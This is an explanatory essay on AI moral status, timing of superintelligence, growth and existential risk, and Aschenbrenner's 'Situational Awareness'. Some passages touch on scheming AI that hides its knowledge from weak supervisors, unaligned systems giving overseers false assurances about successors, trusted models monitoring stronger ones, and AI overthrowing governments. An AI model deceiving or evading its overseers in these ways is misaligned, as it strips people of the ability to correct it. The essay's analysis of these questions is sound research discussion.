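Barnett also thinks many kinds of conscious mind might come to want plenty of good experiences, because the idea is simple. Shah thinks people came to want this partly because they feel pleasure, pain and empathy, and he doubts that AI training produces these.

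Barnett and Shah turned out to be imagining different kinds of AI. Barnett's unaligned AI has still been through the usual training to be helpful. It is like an employee who doesn't share the boss's goals but does the job and fits in with everybody else. Shah said he might well agree about an AI like that, but would call it a fairly successful case of alignment. This clears up much of the disagreement, but it also limits what Barnett's argument can show, because an AI that had just overthrown every government would not be much like the one he describes.

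Ryan Greenblatt, who works on keeping possibly unaligned AI under control, objected instead to Barnett's expectation that ordinary consumption will be an important source of well-being. Greenblatt expects most well-being to come from people or AI systems that deliberately create it, because they could produce far more of it with the same computers than others would by accident.

A small minority might be enough for this. Suppose 10% of people want computers for running happy minds, and the other 90% compete for status by buying the best land. The land becomes very expensive, and the 10% can buy most of the computers cheaply. In that case, Barnett's figure for household giving is a poor guide to how much good people would eventually do.

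Greenblatt guessed that leaving the future to other people would reduce its value, by Greenblatt's own standards, by a factor of 5 to 20, and that leaving it to unaligned AI would reduce it by a factor of 20 to 100. The geometric means of those ranges are 10 and about 45, which makes human control about 4.5 times as good. Christiano's guess was very close: an aligned future is worth four times as much as an unaligned one. But these are hunches from two people with similar outlooks. Greenblatt also thought the written arguments for human control were rather weak, and found this embarrassing for the field.

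### Putting the assumptions together

A rough calculation shows which of these disagreements matters most. Suppose a future is worth 100 if whoever is in charge deliberately uses its resources to create good lives. It is worth 10 if good lives are only a by-product of other aims, and 0 if nobody feels anything. Give people a 50% chance of creating good lives deliberately. A future under human control is then worth:

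0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55

For AI systems, assume a 70% chance that they are conscious and a 20% chance that they share the aim of creating good lives. A future under AI control is worth:

0.7 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) = 19.6

The figures are invented, but it is easy to change them one at a time.

| Assumptions | Human control | AI control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 55 | 19.6 |
| AI systems are certain to be conscious | 55 | 28 |
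| AI systems are as likely as people to share the aim (50%) | 55 | 38.5 |
| By-product lives are worth 90 | 95 | 64.4 |
| By-product lives are worth 90 and AI systems are certain to be conscious | 95 | 92 |
| People have only a 5% chance of creating good lives deliberately | 14.5 | 19.6 |

Human control still comes out ahead even if AI systems are certain to be conscious. To reverse that result, the chance that they share the aim would have to rise from 20% to about 76%, well above the figure for people. Lowering the estimate for people reverses it much more easily. AI control comes out ahead if people have less than about an 11% chance of using the future well. Barnett's claim that people are selfish therefore matters more to the result than any of his claims about AI minds.

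The fifth row gives his view that the two futures are about equally good. This view requires confidence that AI systems would be conscious, and it requires lives that arise by accident to be nearly as good as planned ones. Greenblatt rejects the second condition.

The calculation leaves out suffering. A human future with digital factory farms or a future under cruel AI could be worth less than nothing. The calculation also slightly overstates the value of a human-run future, because most workers in that economy might be AI systems as well. If they felt nothing, that future would contain fewer good lives too.

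Some philosophers would dispute that AI systems that feel nothing have zero value. Barnett leans towards a kind of utilitarianism in which satisfied preferences count even without feelings. Mogensen argues in *Once More Without Feeling* that a being could be owed respect for its autonomy even if it had no welfare. But respecting such a being is very different from wanting it to replace everyone. To most people, a universe in which machines achieve their goals but nobody enjoys anything sounds empty.

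### People alive now and the case for waiting

Total utilitarianism implies that people are replaceable, which many people reject. On a person-affecting view, what matters is how actions affect people who exist or will exist anyway. If AI systems killed everyone, that would be a catastrophe for the people they killed, even if the AI systems then had marvellous lives.

Barnett agrees that human extinction would be terrible, mainly because everyone alive would die. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades, which will happen without great advances in medicine. He calls the extra concern for humanity's survival "human species preservationism" and considers it a prejudice in favour of one's own species. That seems too quick, because people can object to a violent end to their families, countries and languages without thinking that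 humans are better than every other possible being. Shiller, who rules out force, at least takes this objection seriously.

Even a total utilitarian who suspects that AI systems would make better successors has a reason to keep people in charge for now. On the starting figures, there is a 14% chance that the systems are conscious and also aim to create good lives, which would make their future worth 100. If people could find out whether this was true, and otherwise kept control, for a future worth 55, the expected value would be 0.14 × 100 + 0.86 × 55, or about 61. That is better than either keeping control for ever or giving it up at once. Handing control to machines that feel nothing, by mistake, could also be impossible to undo.

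Barnett thinks this argument arbitrarily favours human values. In his view, waiting isn't neutral, because the present generation will die in the meantime and leave the world to people with different values. This is a fair point about whose values would survive, but future people could still decide to hand control to AIs, whereas people who had already lost control couldn't take it back.

The expected value of 61 also depends on people learning something while they wait. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* predicts that philosophers won't make enough progress before the answers are needed, and that various groups will become overconfident in their own solutions while most people do whatever is convenient. That is quite likely. But if people learned nothing and simply stayed in charge, the expected value would only fall to 55, still far above 19.6. On these figures, waiting is a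 mistake only if people would use the future very badly, or if the delay would do too much harm to people alive now.

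## Does delaying advanced AI cost more than it saves?

Barnett opposes slowing AI down mainly because many people alive now would die before advanced AI could help them. Sevilla has a similar reason, and has been unusually specific about how much risk he would accept.

In April 2025 Sevilla wrote that he wanted himself, his friends and his family to benefit from AI, which some effective altruists thought selfish. He said it might make a big difference to some of his older relatives whether explosive growth came in 10 years or in 20. He said he would refuse to wait 100 years to cut the risk that AI would be bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knows would probably be dead by then. He would think seriously about waiting that long if it made the risk 100 times smaller, but he didn't believe anybody actually faced this choice.

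### The price of a year

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced many people to the idea that superintelligence could be dangerous. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he estimates that 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive.

If AI will either kill everyone or end the deaths that now occur each year, a one-year delay means that 0.75% of people alive today die before AI could save them. Counting only people alive today, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of AI killing everyone by roughly 0.75 percentage points.

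The risk has to fall by slightly less than 0.75 points, because some of the people who die during the wait would have died in a failed launch anyway. With a 15% risk, launching today would save 85 people in every 100 on average. After a year's wait, 99.25 of those 100 are still alive. To save 85 of them, the risk has to fall to about 14.4%, a cut of 0.64 points.

Roughly 8% of today's population would die during a ten-year delay. To make up for those deaths, the delay would have to cut AI risk from 15% to about 7.6%. For an 80-year-old, who has a roughly 5% chance of dying each year, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk by more than four points. Someone who thinks mainly of elderly relatives therefore has a much stronger reason to hurry than someone who thinks of the whole population.

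Hardly any of today's people would still be alive after a century, though multiplying the world's annual death rate of 0.75% by 100 would give a figure of a quarter. That rate stays low partly because babies keep replacing the old, but this calculation covers only people alive today, whose death rate rises as they age.

The benefit of waiting may also shrink over time. Suppose safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 15%, the first year of delay cuts it by 1.5 percentage points, about twice the cut needed to make up for the deaths during that year. After seven or eight years, the yearly cut is too small to make up for them. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends mostly on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody knows.

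Sevilla's refusal of the 100-year wait clearly follows if only people alive today matter. Launching now would save 85% of them, while launching in a century would save almost none, however safe AI had become, because they would already be dead. But if Sevilla would seriously consider waiting that long for a risk 100 times smaller, he presumably gives some weight to people who haven't been born yet.

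The calculation also depends on how much AI would improve people's health. If it prevented only half of all deaths, a year's delay would lose about half as many lives. The 15% in Sevilla's example covers every way AI could be bad for the world, including some that would leave most people alive.

### Counting future people

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known argument for accepting very long delays, though it begins by showing how much delay could lose. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives.

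Bostrom concluded that even a total utilitarian should put avoiding extinction ahead of advancing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much in expectation as a delay of 10 million years.

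By that measure, the 14 points in Sevilla's example would justify a delay of 140 million years, but they require only 100. The two ways of counting give such different answers that no plausible estimate of AI risk could reconcile them.

In the same paper, Bostrom argued that someone with a person-affecting view should care about speed as well as safety, because people alive today can enjoy a wonderful future only if they live to see it. Such a person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Bostrom did not work out where the balance lay until 23 years later, in his 2026 paper. Because he had already raised the question, that paper looks less like a change of sides than it might to someone who knew only his warnings.

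### When to have the operation

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die of the disease before long without the operation.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, everyone has the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as:

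(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure is striking, but "never" is a poor alternative to compare with, since hardly anybody wants to ban superintelligence for ever. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who call for a ban with no end date, seem to want people to build it eventually. Bostrom therefore also asks how long it would be best to wait if the risk kept falling. His answer is:

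t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here t* is the best number of years to wait before launch, p₀ is the risk that launching today would kill everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. People's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. The table shows some results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

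| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are justified when the starting risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, an early launch is better because waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the delay can be short because the work is soon done.

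These results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the table is to launch now. If people care 3% less about each later year of life, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the best choice is again to launch now. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

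The assumed death rate matters a great deal for short waits. To give people an average of 40 years left, Bostrom sets their chance of dying at a constant 2.5% a year, more than three times the real figure of 0.75%. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths are decades away, but the constant rate puts many of them in the next few years. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the formula gives a wait of eight months. With a death rate of 0.75%, it gives about 11 years, or perhaps ten after allowing for the ageing of today's population. On the real death rate, then, even people who care only about those alive today might want to wait a decade.

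### Hurrying towards AGI, then pausing

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the years before AGI exists from a pause between building it and putting it to general use. He expects safety research to go much faster during the pause, when researchers can test the actual system and use it in their work.

In one version, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. If people pause between getting AGI and launching it, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years and by 25% over the next year. The five years before AGI would therefore cut the risk by about 23%, while the first 1.3 years of the pause would cut it by about 48%. If the starting risk is 20% and people could get AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and launch it after a 1.3-year pause, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed.

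Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is an argument for acceleration, at least before AGI, but it depends on a pause between reaching AGI and launching it. If people hurry to AGI and launch it immediately, they miss both the five years of slower safety work and the 1.3 years of faster work. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause would be for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but he also says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a matter of months.

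The rates of safety progress are assumed, not measured. The claim that researchers learn faster from the real system is reasonable, because they can't test a system that doesn't exist. It is less certain that they could trust the results if the system were trying to deceive them.

The best date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and very poor people have less to lose from a failed launch and may not survive a long wait, so an earlier date suits them better than it suits young people in good health. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but people also want their parents to live, and he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

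### Do people care only about staying alive?

Jan Kulveit objected in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that even people alive now want things that a count of healthy years leaves out. They may want their children to have happy lives, or the world not to end. Another commenter imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but in Bostrom's model it would be no loss.

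Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. A third commenter pointed to falling birth rates, and to surveys in which people didn't regard human extinction as uniquely bad. This is decent evidence that people care less about the future than longtermists do, but not that they care nothing about it, and even modest concern could justify a longer wait. If people valued humanity's survival as much as the lives of 10% of people now alive, for instance, that would give them another reason to avoid extinction but no reason to hurry.

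In a footnote, Bostrom also allows the model's risk figure to stand for the fraction of the population that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. One critic noted that killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement under the model, because the average would be 42 years each instead of 40. Most people would find that distribution appalling. A gamble in which everyone faces the same risk is at least fairer, but the eight billion people involved have not been asked to consent to it.

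Other commenters worried about fates worse than death, such as powerful people aligning AI to themselves and using it to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom's model can't represent this danger because its worst outcome is death. If such a future were likely enough, the extra years of life that superintelligence might bring would be a harm, and a longer wait might be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were low.

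Medicine might also extend people's lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later) would make longer waits worthwhile. In one of his scenarios, where AGI has just arrived and carries a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. It would be 6.3 years if ordinary medicine had already cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. He doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is, which is a serious gap because someone who wants to save today's elderly could work on ageing directly, without putting everyone else at risk.

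### What Bostrom doesn't recommend

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarises it under a heading that includes the words "we should go for it". Kulveit had expected people to use the paper as vague support for going faster.

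Bostrom is more cautious and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. He wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it's worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view. He had also planned to study the best timing for reducing existential risk, but set that aside.

He does list many ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt military projects or let a temporary ban become permanent. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced much more suddenly when it ended. These are good reasons to plan a pause carefully, but they don't show that going ahead without one would be safer. Some also apply to a badly timed brief pause as much as to a long one.

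### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

People who give weight to future generations may still favour speed if waiting is itself dangerous. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against the risk of some other catastrophe happening first. Suppose the other risks are 0.1% a year and safety work removes 5% of the remaining AI risk each year. Waiting lowers the total risk until AI risk is down to about 2%. After that, another year removes less than 0.1 percentage points of AI risk and adds 0.1 points of other risk. If AI risk started at 10%, the wait would last about 31 years. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble.

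Leopold Aschenbrenner had already made a broader argument of this kind in 2020, about three years before he took a safety job at OpenAI. In the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, he suggested that humanity might be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not enough wealth to spend much on safety. He argued that faster growth would raise the risk at first but could improve humanity's chances of survival by getting it through the dangerous period sooner.

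The Oxford economist Philip Trammell later became the lead author. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. The chance that humanity never suffers one is:

S∞ = exp(−∫δ dt)

The integral adds up the hazard over all future years. If the hazard is 0.1% a year for 100 years and then disappears, the total is 0.1 and the chance of catastrophe is about 9.5%. If humanity gets through the same stages of technology in 50 years, the total is 0.05 and the chance is about 4.9%. Speed helps here because the danger comes from spending time at each stage. But if the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe will eventually happen regardless of speed.

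To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption for safety:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, and δ̄ sets the overall level of danger. With α above zero, better technology is more dangerous unless people spend more on safety. With β greater than both α and 1, safety spending can more than offset this danger, though it has diminishing returns.

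Poor people need most of what they produce, so at first the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises. As people get richer, they care less about another car or holiday and more about staying alive, so the planner spends more on safety and the hazard eventually falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and faster growth in all technology improves that chance. If γ is 1 or less, people continue to value extra consumption too highly, and a catastrophe eventually happens however fast technology grows. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a common estimate in economics.

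With their figures, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points per year. When one counts the deaths of people alive now, a year's delay needs to cut risk by about ten times that yearly gain. On their figures, delaying AI for a year would be worth it if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by even 0.1 points, even if it also held back all other technology by a year.

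### Why AI fits the model poorly

The model assumes that the danger comes from having a technology, but with AI, much of the danger may come from developing the next one. A reader of the original draft raised this objection in the discussion of *Existential risk and economic growth*, arguing that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard should fall close to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer this by imagining a return to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

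They also study risk from development itself, by letting the hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Suppose developers will build five generations of AI, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they build them twice as fast and the risk of each stays at 1%, the total risk doesn't change, and ζ is 1. If the risk of each generation doubles because testers have half as long to find faults, the total risk doubles, and ζ is 2. Without any change in safety policy, going faster is safer only if ζ is below 1.

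The planner can change the answer by spending more on safety when progress speeds up. Once such spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as:

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5, so hurrying would have to make development much more dangerous before it raised the total. This limit is surprisingly generous, and it relies partly on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against several new technologies. Testing sewage for new viruses can do this, but having experts examine a new AI model doesn't, because they have to do it again for the next one.

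The result also assumes that the planner makes the best choice between consumption and safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note a reason to doubt this. Carl Shulman, who now works at Aschenbrenner's fund, and a co-author think governments spend far less on preventing catastrophes than they should, even if those governments care only moderately about the future.

The model describes faster progress in every technology at once, including those that make people safer. This is another limit, and it matters even more for companies such as Mechanize. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and humanity's chance of long-term survival falls from above zero to zero. Making AI more capable without speeding up alignment research is closer to this example than to their main result. They say explicitly that they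 are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and they support well-targeted safety measures that don't slow general progress very much.

Earlier work on growth and risk gives them only qualified support. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls Aschenbrenner's case for acceleration counter-intuitive and says it applies only in some scenarios. It concludes from the economic models that, other things being equal, safety deserves more consideration than faster growth.

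In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) also make their own claim more precise. They say that some positive rate of growth usually minimizes total risk, and that this rate may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases wealth and reduces risk, while above it the extra wealth comes with more risk. Growth of 2% a year might well be too slow by this standard, but that doesn't show that the 30% a year the Mechanize founders hope for would be safe.

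The 2024 model has no AI system that could take over, so the planner can always use new wealth to make people safer, however dangerous technology becomes. If AI took that power away, being richer would no longer help. The planner also has no rivals, whereas any government that slowed AI down would have to consider what other countries might do in the meantime.

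## How did an OpenAI safety researcher come to argue for a national race?

The planner in the growth model Aschenbrenner drafted in 2020 has no rivals, but in *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June 2024, he gives competition with China as one of the main reasons to hurry. He had just spent about a year working on how to control superintelligence, and he presents the race as part of the solution to that problem.

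### From Columbia to OpenAI

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, according to Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, and enrolled at Columbia at 15. Goldman reports that he won a grant from Tyler Cowen's Emergent Ventures at 17 and graduated at the top of his class at 19. While a student, he interned at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre for research on how to do the most good over the very long run, and wrote a paper there with Trammell. He then worked at the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed along with FTX in November 2022.

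Four months later he published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. He estimated that the world had about 300 alignment researchers and at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. OpenAI employed around 400 people, about seven of whom worked on aligning systems smarter than humans.

He was also rude about much of the work. He thought Christiano was trying to solve alignment with elaborate mathematical proofs, although nearly all progress in AI had come from experiments. He doubted that researchers could reverse-engineer a large neural network in time. The AI companies planned to use slightly smarter AI to help people supervise still smarter AI. He considered this the most plausible plan, but thought it should be the backup.

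Even so, he called alignment a solvable problem. He argued that people had put less effort into it than into building GPT-4, so their failure to solve it showed very little. He wanted a billion-dollar effort on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID vaccines into use.

A few hundred people failing to solve alignment is weak evidence that it can't be solved, but it is no evidence that it can be. A commenter on the essay thought alignment might be impossible even in principle, and worried that calling it solvable would encourage companies to rush ahead, hoping somebody would solve it in time.

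### The weak-to-strong experiment

Aschenbrenner then joined OpenAI's new Superalignment team. In one project, the team studied how people might supervise an AI system much smarter than they are. Nobody had such a system, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

For example, suppose a small model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, and a large model would get 90% if researchers trained it on the right answers. Instead, they train it on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and then test it. If it scores 60%, it has probably just learned to imitate the small model. If it scores 75%, it has closed half of the gap between 60% and 90%, presumably because its earlier training had already covered much of the subject and it learned the intended task from the small model's answers despite the mistakes.

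In *Superalignment*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says the large models closed some of the gap, but certainly not all, and that researchers could improve the result a lot in simple settings. He hopes a superhuman model will likewise already know whether it is breaking the law, so that even a weak supervisor can get it to apply that knowledge.

It was a clever way to use existing models to study a future problem. But unlike a scheming AI, the large model had no reason to hide what it knew. People's mistakes may also be harder for an AI to recognise than a small model's. The result is encouraging mainly for AI that is willing to learn what its supervisors mean.

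### Two accounts of the firing

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He had sent it to three outside researchers for comments, which he described as totally normal at OpenAI at the time.

He believed the real reason he lost his job was his earlier memo about the company's poor security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the concerns he raised, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation", and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims about its security and his departure. He says he did share a document with outsiders, so the dispute is about whether this broke the rules as people at OpenAI then understood them, and whether it was why he lost his job. Goldman reports both versions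 without choosing between them.

*Situational Awareness* came out two months later. The security of AI companies, the subject of his memo, had become essential to his argument.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, which measures progress in orders of magnitude of "effective compute". This combines the amount of computing developers use to train a model with how efficiently they use it. An algorithm that gets the same result from a tenth of the computing counts as one order of magnitude, just as ten times as many chips would.

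He estimates that training computing had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of roughly 3.2. Algorithms had been improving at about the same rate. If both trends continued for four years after GPT-4, the gain would be:

10^(0.5 × 4) × 10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 × 100 = 10,000

His own best guess for the end of 2027 is higher, at about 100,000, with a range from 1,000 to a million. The extra factor of ten could come from an unusually large data centre, which he thought plausible, or from the starting date. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the same trends from then until the end of 2027 give a factor of about 200,000. He says that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory in 2027 could train an equally good model in a minute. Three months is about 130,000 minutes, so this roughly matches his best guess.

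The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about the same size. GPT-4 used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, and better algorithms added a factor of 10 to 100. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student. He argues that another jump of that size could well produce a model that can do the work of an AI researcher.

The arithmetic is much firmer than the comparison with schoolchildren. It doesn't show what a further factor of 100,000 would let a model do, and a preschooler who becomes a high-school student doesn't necessarily become a good researcher. Aschenbrenner took part of his evidence on algorithms from a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu, who found that image-recognition models had improved at about half an order of magnitude a year. Although they agreed with him about the trend, Erdil and Besiroglu still expected in 2025 that AI able to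 do every remote job would arrive around 2040 or 2045, well over a decade later than he did.

Aschenbrenner also relies on what he calls "unhobbling", removing obvious limits on what a model can do with the abilities it already has. Examples include letting a model work through a mathematics problem in steps and giving it a web browser. He cites tests by METR in which agents built on the same GPT-4 base model went from completing 5% of tasks to nearly 40% through further training, tools and supporting software.

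He expected the biggest gain to come from giving models more time to think. In 2024 a model could usefully think for a few hundred tokens (pieces of words), which he compared to a person spending a few minutes on a problem. A model that could stay coherent for millions of tokens would be more like someone who had spent months on it. With these improvements, he thought, chatbots would become something like remote colleagues who could take on a project and deliver the finished work weeks later.

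The main risk to the forecast was that developers were running out of training text. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public copy of the web held only about 30 trillion once duplicates were removed. Aschenbrenner thought there was a very real chance that progress would stall. But he guessed that developers would solve this by having models practise, fail and try again, as a student does with textbook exercises. Mechanize later sold RL environments for this kind of practice, so he was right about where the industry would look for a solution.

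### From automated research to a government project

Aschenbrenner expects an intelligence explosion once AI can do the work of an AI researcher. *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when it was written. By what he considers a cautious estimate, a million times as much research would make algorithms improve ten times as fast, so a decade of progress would take a year.

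Aschenbrenner regards the supply of computing for experiments as the most important obstacle. His friend James Bradbury asked why the tens of thousands of academic researchers in machine learning contribute so little to the leading models if more research effort helps so much. Aschenbrenner calls this perhaps the most compelling version of the objection. He replies that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments, since they could check every line of code, remember every earlier result and develop better instincts about what would work. He says colleagues at AI laboratories agreed that avoiding bugs and pointless runs could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. If so, most of the tenfold speed-up might come from more careful work, though the estimate is informal and comes from people guessing about their own jobs.

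He expected systems that could nearly automate AI research in 2026 or 2027, full automation and the tenfold speed-up by 2028, and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what better technology can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. If superintelligence can produce decades of military research in a few years, a country that gets it two years before its rivals could have a similar advantage, perhaps even over one with nuclear weapons.

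China was behind in 2024, but Aschenbrenner thought it could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms and models. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. Its chips were worse, but he thought they were good enough. America's main advantage was in algorithms, which he thought might soon be worth as much as having a data centre 10 or even 100 times bigger. China could steal them by spying on laboratories that barely protected them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his prediction that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Stealing a finished model would help China even more, because the model would be an automated AI researcher that could start China's own intelligence explosion.

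He concludes that companies can't manage this alone. *The Project* predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running some kind of AGI programme, probably through contracts like those it has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. America would share the work with close allies. It would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own, much as it once offered them civilian nuclear technology.

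Aschenbrenner insists that this is mainly a prediction. He says he almost never favours heavy government involvement in industry, and that he thought the same about AGI until he joined an AI laboratory. But he is also recommending the project, since he calls it the only sane option and says that if it is inevitable, an earlier start would be better. Policymakers and national security officials passed the essay around, according to Goldman. Officials who believe the prediction could help bring it about.

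### The race as a safety measure

Aschenbrenner wants an American lead partly so that America can slow down without losing it. He imagines developers "cashing in" part of the lead by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure their systems are safe. With a 24-month lead, they would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but with a two-month lead they would end up four months behind, and he expects they would not pause. A treaty could also make room for a pause, but he considers one fanciful because each side would have too much to gain by breaking out first.

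Unlike the Mechanize founders, Aschenbrenner would delay advanced AI at the most dangerous moment if the lead were big enough. Many safety researchers doubt that a race would produce a lead that anyone was willing to use for that delay.

He needs the extra time because he thinks alignment can be solved but hasn't been yet. In *Superalignment* he says that developers can't yet guarantee that a superhuman system would follow even basic rules, such as not lying or breaking the law. He expects researchers to "muddle through" by first aligning systems that are somewhat smarter than people, using methods such as AI assistants that point out suspicious lines of code. If they could trust those systems, they would put millions of copies to work on aligning the next generation.

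The difficulty is deciding whether to trust them. A system that isn't aligned might give false assurances about its successor, and people would have less than a year to notice. Aschenbrenner finds this prospect terrifying and wants further defences in case alignment fails, including data centres with no connection to the outside world and weaker, trusted models that monitor the stronger ones.

One of these defences conflicts with his forecast. He wants developers to put off training AI on the results of long tasks for as long as possible, because a model that learns by trial and error to make money, for example, may also learn that fraud works. Yet he expects AI to become a capable colleague by learning to handle long projects, and thinks it may learn this through reinforcement learning. He suggests that a small amount of this training might be enough, but Mechanize's whole business was to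 supply more of it.

He also ranks the dangers differently from many of his former colleagues. Unaligned superintelligence, he writes, is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons, destructive wars and dictators who could use AI to stay in power for ever. Someone with those priorities would worry less about moving fast and more about a rival getting there first. In a footnote, he says he has argued strongly against an AI pause.

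### What changed, and what didn't

Aschenbrenner was already worried about China in 2023, before he lost his job as a safety researcher. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, a companion to his essay on the shortage of alignment researchers, he wrote that he didn't want "Xi Jinping Thought to rule the world" and that the first country to reach AGI could gain a decisive advantage. He already thought that alignment was solvable, that human feedback would stop working on superhuman systems, and that the public would wake up to AI as suddenly as it had to COVID. His 2020 paper had argued that faster growth could make humanity safer.

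In 2023 he argued that a country had to solve alignment to win the race to AGI. He expected frightened voters, journalists and officials to stop any company from releasing an AI system that might destroy the world, so the side with a convincing solution would be able to use its AGI first. In 2024 he argued instead that America had to be ahead to have time to solve alignment.

Under the 2023 argument, even a company that cared only about beating China should have spent heavily on alignment, because it would need alignment to deploy AGI. The 2024 argument makes safety depend on who is ahead, so anything that extends the American lead can count as a safety measure, including new power stations and gas wells.

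The earlier argument may have been too hopeful. Companies have kept releasing more capable models without a solution to alignment that everybody accepts, and the public hasn't stopped them. By 2024 Aschenbrenner was complaining that no laboratory had shown much willingness to sacrifice anything for safety.

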